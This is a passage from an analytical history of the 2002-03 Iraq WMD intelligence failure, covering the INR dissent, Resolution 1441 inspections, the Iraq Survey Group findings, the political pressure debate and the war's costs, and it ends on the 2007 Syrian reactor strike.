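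There is a separate dispute over whether political pressure contributed. The commission found no evidence that it did, while the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the sudden shift in judgements suggests pressure but does not prove it.

### The State Department's dissent

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) reached a different conclusion about the nuclear programme. It agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire relevant capabilities. But it did not think the activity amounted to "a compelling case" that Iraq had a full programme. The bureau wrote that Iraq might have one, but that the evidence was inadequate to support that judgement.

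INR's reasoning was better than the majority's because it considered what a secret centrifuge programme would probably look like. Iraq had made unusually little effort to hide its purchases of the aluminium tubes, which would be strange if they were for a bomb. INR also cited the large quantities and the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and it deferred to the Energy Department on whether they suited centrifuges. It found some of Iraq's other purchases troubling, such as machine tools, but Iraq had begun seeking them well before the inspectors left, so they were poor evidence that it had restarted the programme afterwards. INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious", but in the rush that comment ended up in an annex about the tubes, where few readers would have looked for it.

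The majority was less united than it appeared. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion, relying on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its treatment of its nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and the Niger reports. This evidence was weak, and the drafters got some of it wrong. For example, they wrote that many workers at a planned magnet factory came from the old centrifuge programme, when they came from the electromagnetic one. An Energy Department analyst later said that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. Anyone who accepted both the CIA's view that the conclusion depended on the tubes and the Energy Department's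 view that the tubes were for rockets should have agreed with INR.

INR was partly wrong. Even the limited nuclear effort it described was more than the Iraq Survey Group found, and it recorded no similar dissent on chemical or biological weapons. Its most useful contribution was refusing to assume that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme when the inspectors left, or to predict when Iraq would finish "activities it does not now see happening". A president who accepted this view could not have ruled out a nuclear programme, but he would have had no forecast that made it urgent to act before inspectors could look.

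### Short deadlines and prior belief

The three-week deadline explains some of the missing caveats, but the belief that Iraq had the weapons predated the deadline. The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a draft from July, already stated that Iraq "has stockpiles" of chemical and biological agents. By then the CIA had held its view of the tubes for more than a year.

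Having more time did not help much either, because it is useful only to people who are prepared to change their minds. Nearly six months passed between the estimate and the invasion, long enough to examine the Niger documents and check the specifications of an Italian rocket. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November, and the IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The CIA kept to its view and suggested that Iraq had a cover story.

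Past experience influenced the nuclear judgement more than breakout time did, since analysts worried during 2002 that they might be facing another surprise like that of 1991. A short breakout time cannot explain the judgement, because the agencies did not expect Iraq to have a bomb for at least five years. They forecast a year or less only if Iraq obtained material from abroad, and nobody had shown that it was doing so.

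The approaching war did affect how analysts reasoned. Some told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon have to face whatever Iraq had. Leaning that way makes sense when deciding whether to issue protective suits, which do little harm if nobody needs them, but not when deciding whether to invade. The analysts did not say in the estimate that they had done this, so members of Congress who used the estimate to decide on the war could not correct for it.

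## Resolution 1441 and the demand that Iraq prove its own disarmament

On 8 November, five weeks after the American agencies finished their estimate, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1441* (2002), which set the terms for inspectors to return to Iraq. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, would look for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, would look for nuclear work. The resolution also obliged Iraq to account for its past weapons, so Iraq could fail to comply even if the inspectors found nothing.

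### What the Council demanded

In the first paragraph, the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, meaning that Iraq had seriously violated the terms on which the Gulf War ended. The Council cited Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors and to complete the disarmament steps required in 1991, so it did not need to believe that Iraq still had weapons. In the second paragraph, it gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply".

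The third paragraph gave Iraq 30 days to produce a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes, including the precise locations of any stocks. Iraq also had to declare its civilian chemical, biological and nuclear work. Under the fourth paragraph, "false statements or omissions" in the declaration and failure to cooperate would be a further material breach. The word "and", read literally, meant that a faulty declaration alone would not be a breach. But the Council also required Iraq to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally, and actively", and a government that omitted information would not be meeting that requirement. On 19 December the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said that the omissions in Iraq's declaration were another material breach.

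These clauses put the burden of proof on Iraq. As Blix told the Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003), his report of 27 January, Iraq had either to present banned items for destruction or to supply evidence that none remained. This test was easier for a government with weapons, which could hand them over, than for one that had none and lacked documents or witnesses the inspectors would believe.

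The Council was much vaguer about who would decide whether Iraq had complied. The inspectors had to report any interference or non-compliance, and the Council would then meet "to consider the situation". It recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences", but did not say whether it would have to vote before anyone used force. Each side could therefore support the text and interpret it differently. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" but would not stop a state from defending itself if the Council failed to act. France welcomed the two-stage procedure, in which the Council would meet again before deciding what to do.

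### The missing anthrax

Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December, a day before the deadline. Blix found useful new material on missiles and biotechnology for the period since 1998, but most of the declaration reprinted earlier documents and resolved none of the old questions.

Many of those questions went back to the summer of 1991, when Iraq secretly destroyed weapons. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* explains that Saddam ordered this without keeping the documents that could have proved it. Inspectors therefore had to compare what Iraq had once made or bought with what it could show it had used or destroyed. A gap between the two could mean either that Iraq was hiding weapons or that records were missing.

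UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document of 6 March, groups about 100 unresolved questions under 29 headings. Anthrax was among the most serious. The document draws on UNMOVIC's own information and that of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had inspected Iraq in the 1990s.

| Anthrax | Litres | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total production, 1989–90 | 8,445 | Iraq |
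| Possible production, judging by missing growth media | 15,000 to 25,000 | UNSCOM |
| Possible production, judging by equipment | 22,000 to 39,000 | UNSCOM |
| Left in bulk after Iraq had filled its weapons | About 3,400 | Iraq |
| Undeclared agent in early 1991, most likely all anthrax | 7,000 | UNMOVIC |
| Bulk anthrax that might still exist | About 10,000 | UNMOVIC |

The two UNSCOM ranges are estimates of what Iraq could have made, so they are weak evidence of what it did make. The evidence for the extra 7,000 litres was stronger. Iraq said it had stopped production at the end of 1990, but UNMOVIC calculated that two plants could have made that amount in the first two weeks of January 1991. One of them was a vaccine factory where inspectors had found traces of anthrax. Production would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

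Iraq said it had destroyed all of its bulk anthrax in July and August 1991 at Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant. UNSCOM had found live anthrax in the soil there but could not establish how much Iraq had dumped, or when. UNMOVIC doubted Iraq's account because it had information that Iraq had moved the anthrax elsewhere before the Gulf War. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought the anthrax back to a plant that workers were cleaning up before inspectors arrived. It concluded there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed.

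Much of this reasoning was right. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* reported after the invasion that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more than it declared, and had lied about where it stored and dumped them. UNMOVIC went wrong in the last step. It had good reason to doubt that Iraq destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam that summer, but Iraq could have destroyed it elsewhere. According to The Washington Times (2005), Rihab Taha, who had run Al Hakam, told interrogators that her staff moved anthrax to a bungalow near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah in April 1991. She said they deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it nearby later that year.

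The Iraq Survey Group thought there was a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax. But it could not find evidence that Iraq had destroyed all of it, even with the country occupied and senior scientists available for questioning. Iraq would have had great difficulty proving the destruction to UNMOVIC in a few months, though it could have told the truth about where the anthrax went.

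A gap in Iraq's weapons accounts is stronger evidence of hidden weapons if a disarmed Iraq would probably have had complete records. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has kept weapons, and a 95 percent chance that its accounts have gaps if it has. If a disarmed Iraq would have gaps only 10 percent of the time, finding them raises the probability of hidden weapons to about 90 percent. If a disarmed Iraq would have gaps 90 percent of the time because it had destroyed the records too, finding them raises the probability only to 51 percent.

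Blix had reasons to think records existed. He pointed out that the government should have had budgets, letters of credit and production reports. Inspectors also found some 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq's new declaration left out a table showing imports of 650 kilograms of bacterial growth media, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Someone had renumbered the pages, so the omission looked deliberate.

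Even so, Blix did not treat the gaps as proof that Iraq had banned weapons. When Iraqi officials asked for the benefit of the doubt, he answered that UNMOVIC made no presumption either way. He repeated the point after the invasion in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), warning that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing items existed.

### What the inspectors found

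Inspections began on 27 November 2002 and ended on 17 March 2003, the day before the UN withdrew its staff. In those 16 weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148. More than 100 of these sites had never been inspected. Iraq nearly always let inspectors in promptly, and UNMOVIC (2003) saw no convincing evidence that Iraqi officials knew in advance where the inspectors were going.

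The clearest violation was the Al Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq had tested to 183 kilometres, beyond the 150-kilometre limit. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy these missiles, and by the time the inspectors left, Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 it had declared as deployed. Inspectors also found a small number of empty chemical rocket warheads and a laboratory quantity of an ingredient for mustard gas. Iraq said it had overlooked the warheads since 1991. In January Blix thought this possible, but said the warheads might also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg".

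Foreign intelligence agencies gave UNMOVIC tips about where to look. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix said that one tip had led to the documents in the scientist's home, but that inspectors had found no banned items at other sites. At some they found conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving such weapons around. By then UNMOVIC had collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results so far matched what Iraq had declared.

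On 7 March, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Blix reported on two more claims from intelligence agencies. Inspectors looking for mobile germ factories had seen food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. Others had used ground-penetrating radar to look for underground weapons plants and found none.

These failures were more informative than failures at sites chosen at random, because the agencies had presumably named places where they expected to find something. The failures could not rule out small or well-hidden stocks, but they gave reason to doubt the agencies' sources. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

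The nuclear results were more conclusive. ElBaradei told the UN Security Council on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He had found no sign that the aluminium tubes were for anything but rockets, and expected to give a thorough assessment "in the near future", PBS (2003) reported. In April, the IAEA (2003) said that inspections had stopped before it could finish this work. An enrichment plant is much harder to hide than a few tanks of anthrax, so the lack of evidence meant more for the nuclear programme than for biological weapons, although it could not exclude small-scale research.

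Interviews were the weakest part of the inspections. UNMOVIC asked 54 Iraqis for private interviews, and only 14 had given them by the end. At first, everyone inspectors asked insisted on having an official present or meeting at the government's monitoring office. Blix planned to request interviews abroad because people might not speak freely anywhere in Iraq.

Hans Blix told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that Iraq had been taking more initiatives since late January. It was digging up bombs at an old disposal site and had named people who took part in the secret destruction of weapons in 1991. He welcomed these steps but said that, three or four months after the resolution, they were not the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded. He said that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

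Both sides could use this report, because Iraq had not fully complied with the resolution but inspectors had found no stocks of the weapons Iraq was suspected of having. The Bush administration could therefore show that Iraq had breached the resolution without showing that it had these weapons.

### Why the inspections stopped in March

Some supporters of war had expected this outcome. In *Escaping the Inspections Trap* (November 2002), Kenneth Pollack predicted that Saddam would probably cooperate with inspectors without disarming. The Washington Institute warned in December that if the United States accepted partial compliance, inspections would become "enhanced containment" and only delay Iraq's weapons. According to the United Nations, some Security Council members argued on 7 March 2003 that Iraq had made no strategic decision to comply and was destroying missiles only because it faced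 an invasion.

They had a point about the pressure. Blix himself thought it might explain why Iraq was giving inspectors easier access than in the 1990s. If Iraq was cooperating only because an army was on its border, the inspectors needed that army to stay.

By early March the United States had more than 200,000 troops in the region, and keeping them ready to invade was expensive and tiring. Military planners also preferred to fight before the summer, when soldiers in chemical protective suits would suffer badly from the heat.

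The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution with an even shorter diplomatic deadline. Iraq would have missed its final opportunity unless the Council found by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. France threatened a veto, and the sponsors abandoned the resolution on 17 March without a vote. That evening Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. The invasion began on 19 March. Blix recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that he had presented his plan for the remaining inspections the same day.

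The leaders had set their timetable before they heard most of the inspectors' results. Britain's Iraq Inquiry found that by the end of January the prime minister, Tony Blair, had accepted the American plan to take military action by mid-March.

All three deadlines came from the plans of the governments preparing to attack, not from evidence about Iraqi weapons. The American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq was probably still years away from a nuclear bomb. They believed that it already had chemical and biological weapons, so an invasion in March could not stop it from acquiring those. Iraq might use them if the governments waited, but the agencies had warned that it might also use them if it was invaded.

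The United States could have allowed more time for inspections and invaded in the autumn if necessary. It would have had to rotate troops and keep its allies together, and Saddam might have stopped cooperating once the pressure eased. But the IAEA could probably have finished its nuclear assessment, which concerned the most frightening part of the case for war. A few more months would probably not have settled the anthrax question, because the Iraq Survey Group could not fully settle it even with far better access.

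### Why Iraq behaved as if it had weapons

One common explanation, that Saddam was bluffing to make Iran believe he still had the weapons, fits poorly with Iraq's conduct in late 2002, when it readmitted inspectors and declared that it had no such weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, mainly because he feared Iran, but this does not show that he was pretending to have weapons already. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on captured Iraqi records, reports no new evidence of a bluff.

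Braut-Hegghammer offers a better explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020). Iraq had lied so much that telling the truth had become dangerous, because any new admission would prove that its earlier declarations were false and give other governments a reason to keep sanctions in place. Sanctions would also continue if it admitted nothing.

The problem began in 1991. In an Oxford lecture, also called *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), Braut-Hegghammer said that Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to disclose everything at once, because they did not think they could hide such large programmes. But Hussein Kamel decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. After inspectors discovered the convoys of nuclear equipment, each new admission made Iraq seem to tell the truth only when caught.

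That October the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors more to keep its options open than to hide past misconduct. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgment was sensible at the time, but says the agency never seriously reconsidered it, even as Iraq gradually concealed less. Later obstruction could equally have come from officials afraid to reveal what they had done years before.

Saddam also had trouble getting people to obey him. According to Braut-Hegghammer, when Saddam ordered full cooperation before the war, his ministers spent hours persuading officials that the order was genuine. Some Iraqis had hidden valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Even some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

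Taha's staff had a similar reason to keep quiet. They had dumped the anthrax within sight of one of Saddam's palaces, in an area surrounded by the barracks of his elite guard. They told the Iraq Survey Group that they had hidden this chiefly because they were afraid the regime would find out. The group concluded that their deception had "prevented any possibility of the UN accepting the Iraqi account".

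*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more of the blame on the United States and its allies. A threat works only if the target believes complying will end the punishment, and by the late 1990s Washington had made clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam ruled. This explains much of Iraq's conduct in the 1990s but less of what happened in early 2003, when Saddam had ordered cooperation but some of his officials were still hiding papers.

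### Whether Iraq should have had to prove its innocence

Defenders of the resolution can reply that Iraq had brought this burden on itself. It had accepted the duty to disarm as a condition of the 1991 ceasefire, then spent four years denying that it had had a biological weapons programme. Only Iraq knew what it had made and destroyed. If inspectors had to prove that weapons existed, a state would benefit from hiding them well. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and had welcomed inspectors as a way to win trust.

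These are good reasons to make a state with Iraq's record produce the evidence, but they may not justify a war if it fails to. If the penalty is continued monitoring, a mistake does limited harm and the Council can reverse it. UNMOVIC suggested that stronger monitoring might make up for questions that Iraq could never answer. Nobody can reverse an invasion, so a government considering one still needs to know how likely the weapons are to exist. Iraq's failure to prove it had disarmed was some evidence that it still had weapons, but the poorer its records were likely to be either way, the weaker that evidence was.

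The burden was also impossible to meet where the accusation was false. On 12 March Britain proposed six tests that Iraq would have to pass to avoid war. Iraq could have met some of them, for example by finishing the destruction of its missiles or letting 30 scientists travel abroad for interviews. But another required Iraq to agree to surrender the mobile germ laboratories that Curveball had described, and Iraq had no such laboratories.

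## What the search of Iraq found and why the error happened

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for Iraq's weapons. Its investigators could visit suspect sites, read captured documents and question Saddam and many of his senior officials in custody. Their 2004 report opens with the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*.

| Weapon | What had become of the programme | What Iraq could still do in 2003 |
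|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Saddam ended it in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it | Less each year, as its scientists' expertise decayed |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production | Probably make large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months |
| Biological | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its bulk agent, in 1991–92, and dropped the programme around 1995 | Start an elementary programme within weeks or months |
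| Long-range missiles | Iraq appears to have kept no Scud-type missiles after 1991, but later broke the 150-kilometre limit | Continue work on designs with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres, none of them in production |

Iraq had too many conventional munitions for the group to inspect them all, so it concentrated on the depots where chemical weapons seemed most likely. The group also learned that Iraq's intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories that tested poisons, sometimes on people. This was a serious breach of Iraq's obligations, but the group found no evidence that the laboratories had produced chemical or biological weapons.

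### What Saddam wanted once sanctions ended

The group thought that once sanctions ended, Saddam meant to concentrate on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, and hoped to develop a nuclear capability step by step.

The evidence for this intention is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone. Investigators found no written plan or planning staff. Saddam's lieutenants knew his wishes from long acquaintance and occasional remarks, and several senior Iraqis said only that they assumed he would restart the nuclear programme. Many of these witnesses feared prosecution and tended to blame people who were dead or had fled. But the regime had stopped its former nuclear weapons scientists from leaving the country and raised their pay to keep them, which fits the group's conclusion.

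If the conclusion is right, it gives defenders of the war a serious argument. The sanctions restraining Saddam were weakening. Iraq had taken in more than $11 billion outside the approved channels since the early 1990s, and by the end of 1999 it was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. A government that expected sanctions to collapse had reason to worry about Iraq even if it knew no programme existed.

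But this argument gives no reason to invade in March 2003. British analysts thought Iraq would need at least five years after sanctions ended to produce enough fissile material for a bomb, and sanctions had not ended. Inspectors were also back in the country and could have watched for a restart. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the group's findings did not support the British and American governments' prewar claims of existing weapons and an urgent, growing threat. Blair turned to Saddam's intentions after the search failed to find stockpiles.

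### Old information and an unasked question

The Robb-Silberman Commission blamed the American error on scarce information and poor analysis. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reached a similar conclusion in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*. They were former senior intelligence officers under contract to the director of central intelligence, so they knew the agencies well but were not outsiders.

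Most of the agencies' information on Iraqi weapons dated from before late 1998. Until late 2002 they gave higher priority to the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran, and they used much of their technical collection in Iraq to track air defences. When they tried to learn more, they assumed the programmes existed. At about the time of the October estimate, the director's weapons centre described in great detail what analysts still needed to know about Iraq's work, but nobody treated these gaps as a reason to ask whether Iraq was doing the work at all.

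Weapons specialists and experts on Iraqi politics also worked largely apart. The weapons specialists tended to interpret scattered technical evidence as signs of a coherent programme. Colleagues who had studied how two decades of war and sanctions had affected Iraq might have questioned that conclusion.

British intelligence made similar mistakes. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) contains a statement by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, on the findings of his committee, which examined these mistakes that year. He thought some informants had gone wrong because they passed on information through long chains of people or reported on subjects outside their usual knowledge. The Secret Intelligence Service had also relied more than usual on untried agents and had not checked its sources well enough, perhaps because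 budget cuts in the 1990s had left it short of experienced officers. Analysts had been too influenced by having underestimated Iraq before.

The Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016 under John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee. It found that ministers and the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which issues the British agencies' agreed assessments, had made a more basic error by never examining the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons or programmes.

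Poor analysis explains why the agencies were wrong, but it explains less well why they became much more certain during 2002, when they had learned little new.

### Political pressure

In an essay for FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, the political scientist Joshua Rovner attributes that change to politics. He distinguishes direct pressure, such as bullying analysts, from indirect pressure, in which leaders signal the answer they want. In his account, officials in Washington tolerated disagreement about Iraq until the summer of 2002, but then began asking the same questions repeatedly, and analysts could tell which answers were welcome.

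Some of the evidence supports him. When the agencies raised their upper estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile to 500 tonnes, they took the figure from the stockpile's size before the Gulf War, not from new information. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later admitted that the papers written for policymakers had been less cautious than internal ones.

The commission's main evidence against political pressure is that analysts universally denied having changed a judgement because of it. Their denials are strong evidence against bullying, which people tend to notice and resent, but weaker evidence against indirect pressure, because analysts may not realise they have drifted towards the answer policymakers would welcome.

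Rovner has more difficulty explaining the dates. In April 2001 the CIA decided that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, and Curveball's reports were complete by that September. The commission's *Case Study* found that most agencies shared the CIA's view of the tubes, although Rovner suggests it was a minority position. Analysts also resisted the claim that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, even though the administration badly wanted support for it. Pressure therefore probably did not create the belief in Iraqi weapons, though it may well have made analysts express that belief more confidently.

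Publishing their conclusions may also have discouraged the agencies from reconsidering them, because they could not revise them without admitting a public mistake. Butler was surprised that nobody in Britain re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003, as inspectors kept finding little. The Iraq Inquiry thought that Blix's report of 7 March, at the latest, should have prompted a review. Nobody asked the JIC for one, and the JIC did not suggest it.

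Much of the argument in Britain has been about the dossier on Iraqi weapons that the government published in September 2002. A Downing Street press officer had proposed issuing it in the JIC's name to interest the media, and wanted to advertise that its unsupported claims came from intelligence. Butler found no deliberate distortion, and the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text. But both found that the government had conveyed too much certainty. In his foreword, Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, a claim the JIC had not made.

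Specialists in the defence ministry questioned the dossier's certainty while officials were drafting it. Their superiors overruled them based on a new intelligence report that the specialists were not allowed to see. Butler judged that their concerns were justified. This failure to let the right people check the evidence could have happened without any political instruction.

### Whether the intelligence drove the decision

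There is good evidence that leaders had reasons for going to war other than what the agencies told them, contrary to what these explanations assume. Butler found that Britain moved towards stronger action against Iraq in early 2002 without any new development in the intelligence. The JIC regarded Iran, North Korea and Libya as more serious proliferation threats. When Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, saw a draft public paper on all four countries that March, he asked for Iraq to come first. He wrote that the paper had to show why Iraq was an exceptional threat, but that it "does not quite do this yet".

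The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made leaders less willing to live with a danger they had tolerated before. In the threshold formula, the probability that Iraq had weapons was much the same, but M, the harm leaders expected from leaving Iraq alone, had risen.

British officials at first set a high standard of proof. In March 2002 they accepted that the Security Council would want evidence of an Iraqi breach that was "incontrovertible and of large-scale activity", and that they did not have such evidence. A year later, when Britain joined the invasion, they had still not persuaded a majority of the Council.

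Leaders also used intelligence selectively. Kerr and colleagues found that the American agencies had accurately forecast how Iraq's ethnic and tribal groups would react after Saddam fell, but that policymakers gave these forecasts little attention. The JIC warned in February 2003 that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaeda, and that Iraqi chemical or biological material might reach terrorists if the regime collapsed. Blair later said he had recognised the danger of provoking what he was trying to avoid, but judged that leaving Iraq alone was riskier.

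Kerr and colleagues nevertheless thought that policymakers had deferred to the agencies on weapons, where the agencies' secret information seemed to give them special expertise. Both views can be right, since leaders may have wanted to remove Saddam for several reasons and still have believed what they were told about his weapons. They also needed the intelligence to win support. The British government wrote its dossier to persuade Parliament, and on 18 March 2003 it asked the House of Commons to approve force specifically to disarm Iraq. Without the claims about weapons, Blair might have lost that vote, although the United States could have invaded without Britain.

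Robin Cook accepted much of the intelligence but still opposed the war, and resigned from the British cabinet the day before the vote. He thought Iraq probably had biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions, but said it had had them since the 1980s and asked why disarming it had become so urgent. Better intelligence would have corrected his belief about the weapons, but he could see without it that the deadline was unsupported.

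### A reasonable belief that was false

The political scientist Robert Jervis partly defended the analysts in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He accepted that they had made many errors, but argued that correcting them would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. Given Saddam's record, the simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide. Other major intelligence services thought so too, including those of countries that opposed the war, and pressure from Washington does not easily explain their agreement.

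Jervis is probably right about chemical and biological weapons. Suppose analysts were 85 percent sure in November 2002 that Iraq had hidden stocks, and that inspectors had an even chance of finding them by March if they existed. Finding none would lower the probability only to 74 percent. A careful analyst could still have believed that the stocks existed on the eve of the invasion, though with nearly twice as much doubt as in November.

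The error is much harder to defend for nuclear weapons than for the weapons Iraq had supposedly possessed for years. If analysts began with a 60 percent probability that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and inspectors had a 90 percent chance of detecting a revived programme, finding nothing would reduce the probability to 13 percent. State Department analysts had also reached a more cautious judgement in October 2002. Analysts therefore had the best opportunity to correct the judgement about the nuclear threat, which did most to make the war seem urgent.

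### How a rational state could attack an innocent one

Jervis's argument is about what analysts could reasonably believe. Debs and Monteiro argue that a government can also be acting rationally when it attacks a state that has no weapons programme, and their main example is the invasion of Iraq. Their argument applies when a new weapon would greatly shift the balance of power and work on it is hard to observe.

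If a state can arm in secret and its rival promises never to strike without proof, the state has a strong incentive to arm. If the rival expects the state to arm, it should strike. But if a strike is certain, arming is a waste of money, so the state won't arm, and the rival then has no reason to strike. Neither side can settle on one predictable choice, so the state sometimes arms and the rival sometimes strikes without knowing whether the state has armed.

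A simplified example shows how often this can go wrong. Suppose that, as in the first example of the threshold formula, the rival should strike when the probability of a programme is above 20 percent. The suspected state spends 10 on a secret programme and values a finished weapon at 40. An attack destroys any programme and does the same other damage whether or not one exists. If the rival strikes with probability r, the state gains by building when 40(1 − r) is greater than 10, that is, when r is below 75 percent.

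When the state builds 20 percent of the time and the rival strikes 75 percent of the time, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. But since the rival cannot tell when the state is building, 80 percent of its attacks hit the state when it is not building. Debs and Monteiro find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to be fought against states that are not arming. The example suggests this is because a reliable attack deters most building, so few of the states attacked have anything to destroy.

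The example shows that a mistaken attack need not come from stupidity or bad faith, but it does not show that the invasion of Iraq was a rational mistake. The rival in the example knows the true odds and weighs them correctly, whereas the American agencies misread much of their evidence. The rival also has no chance to learn more before it acts, while in March 2003 inspectors were in Iraq and asking for a few more months. The argument also depends on a large shift in power, which only a nuclear weapon was likely to bring. It leaves out domestic politics and any harm from attacking a state that does have a programme. Careless and rational governments can both attack a state that has no weapons, so Iraq's lack of weapons does not show which kind of government attacked it.

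### What the mistake cost

By the time British combat troops left in 2009, the war had killed 179 British and almost 4,500 American personnel and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). Estimates that include indirect deaths, such as those from the collapse of medical care, are higher and less certain. Amy Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Iraqi households and estimated in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013 that the war had caused about 405,000 deaths by mid-2011, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000.

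The Congressional Research Service counted $815 billion in American war funding for Iraq up to 2014. Neta Crawford's 2023 estimate for Brown University's Costs of War project was $1.79 trillion for Iraq and Syria together, or $2.89 trillion with veterans' care until 2050. Her figures are higher partly because they include the later war against Islamic State and spending outside the war budget.

Much of this harm came from the collapse of the state and the fighting afterwards, and would have followed even if Iraq had possessed the weapons. Leaders should have counted it whatever they believed about the intelligence. They had warnings, including one in September 2002 from the British ambassador in Washington, who wrote that occupying Iraq would "probably make pacifying Afghanistan look like child's play". Yet the Iraq Inquiry found that British ministers and senior officials never commissioned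 a systematic comparison of their options and the risks. Underestimating the harm of an invasion lowers the threshold for launching one. If F in the first threshold example were 80 instead of 20, the threshold would be 50 percent instead of 20 percent.

The war also damaged trust in later intelligence. Rovner describes lasting suspicion between analysts, who felt politicians had manipulated their work, and politicians, who came close to accusing the analysts of subversion. The public became more sceptical too. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support in principle military action against Syria, after the JIC judged that Syrian forces were very probably behind a chemical attack near Damascus. The prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and the Commons voted against him by 285 to 272. Less than three weeks later, UN inspectors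 confirmed that the attack had used the nerve agent sarin.

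## The United States and Israel weigh a strike on Syria's reactor in 2007

Four years after the invasion of Iraq, Israel showed the Bush administration photographs of a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, beside the Euphrates. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President Bush to bomb it. American analysts were sure it was a reactor but had not found the other parts of a weapons programme, and Bush refused. Israel had much the same evidence and destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

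### How the reactor came to light

The CIA had collected scattered reports of nuclear ties between Syria and North Korea since 2001, its former director Michael Hayden said in Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*. In 2004 American satellite analysts noticed the building at al-Kibar and labelled it "enigmatic". Syria had added outer walls to hide the shape of the reactor hall, and Hayden said that it looked like a Walmart from the air. Vice President Cheney had asked for years about reports that North Korean nuclear officials were travelling to Syria. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), who served in the administration, recall in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* that analysts acknowledged these reports but had low confidence that any nuclear cooperation existed, because they had no hard evidence of it.

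Israel was no better informed. Amos Yadlin, then its head of military intelligence, rated Israel's knowledge of Syrian nuclear work in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), the fullest account of what changed, reports that Mossad agents broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission in early March 2007 and copied files from his computer. The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* cites press reports that Mossad instead got into a Syrian official's laptop in London in 2006.

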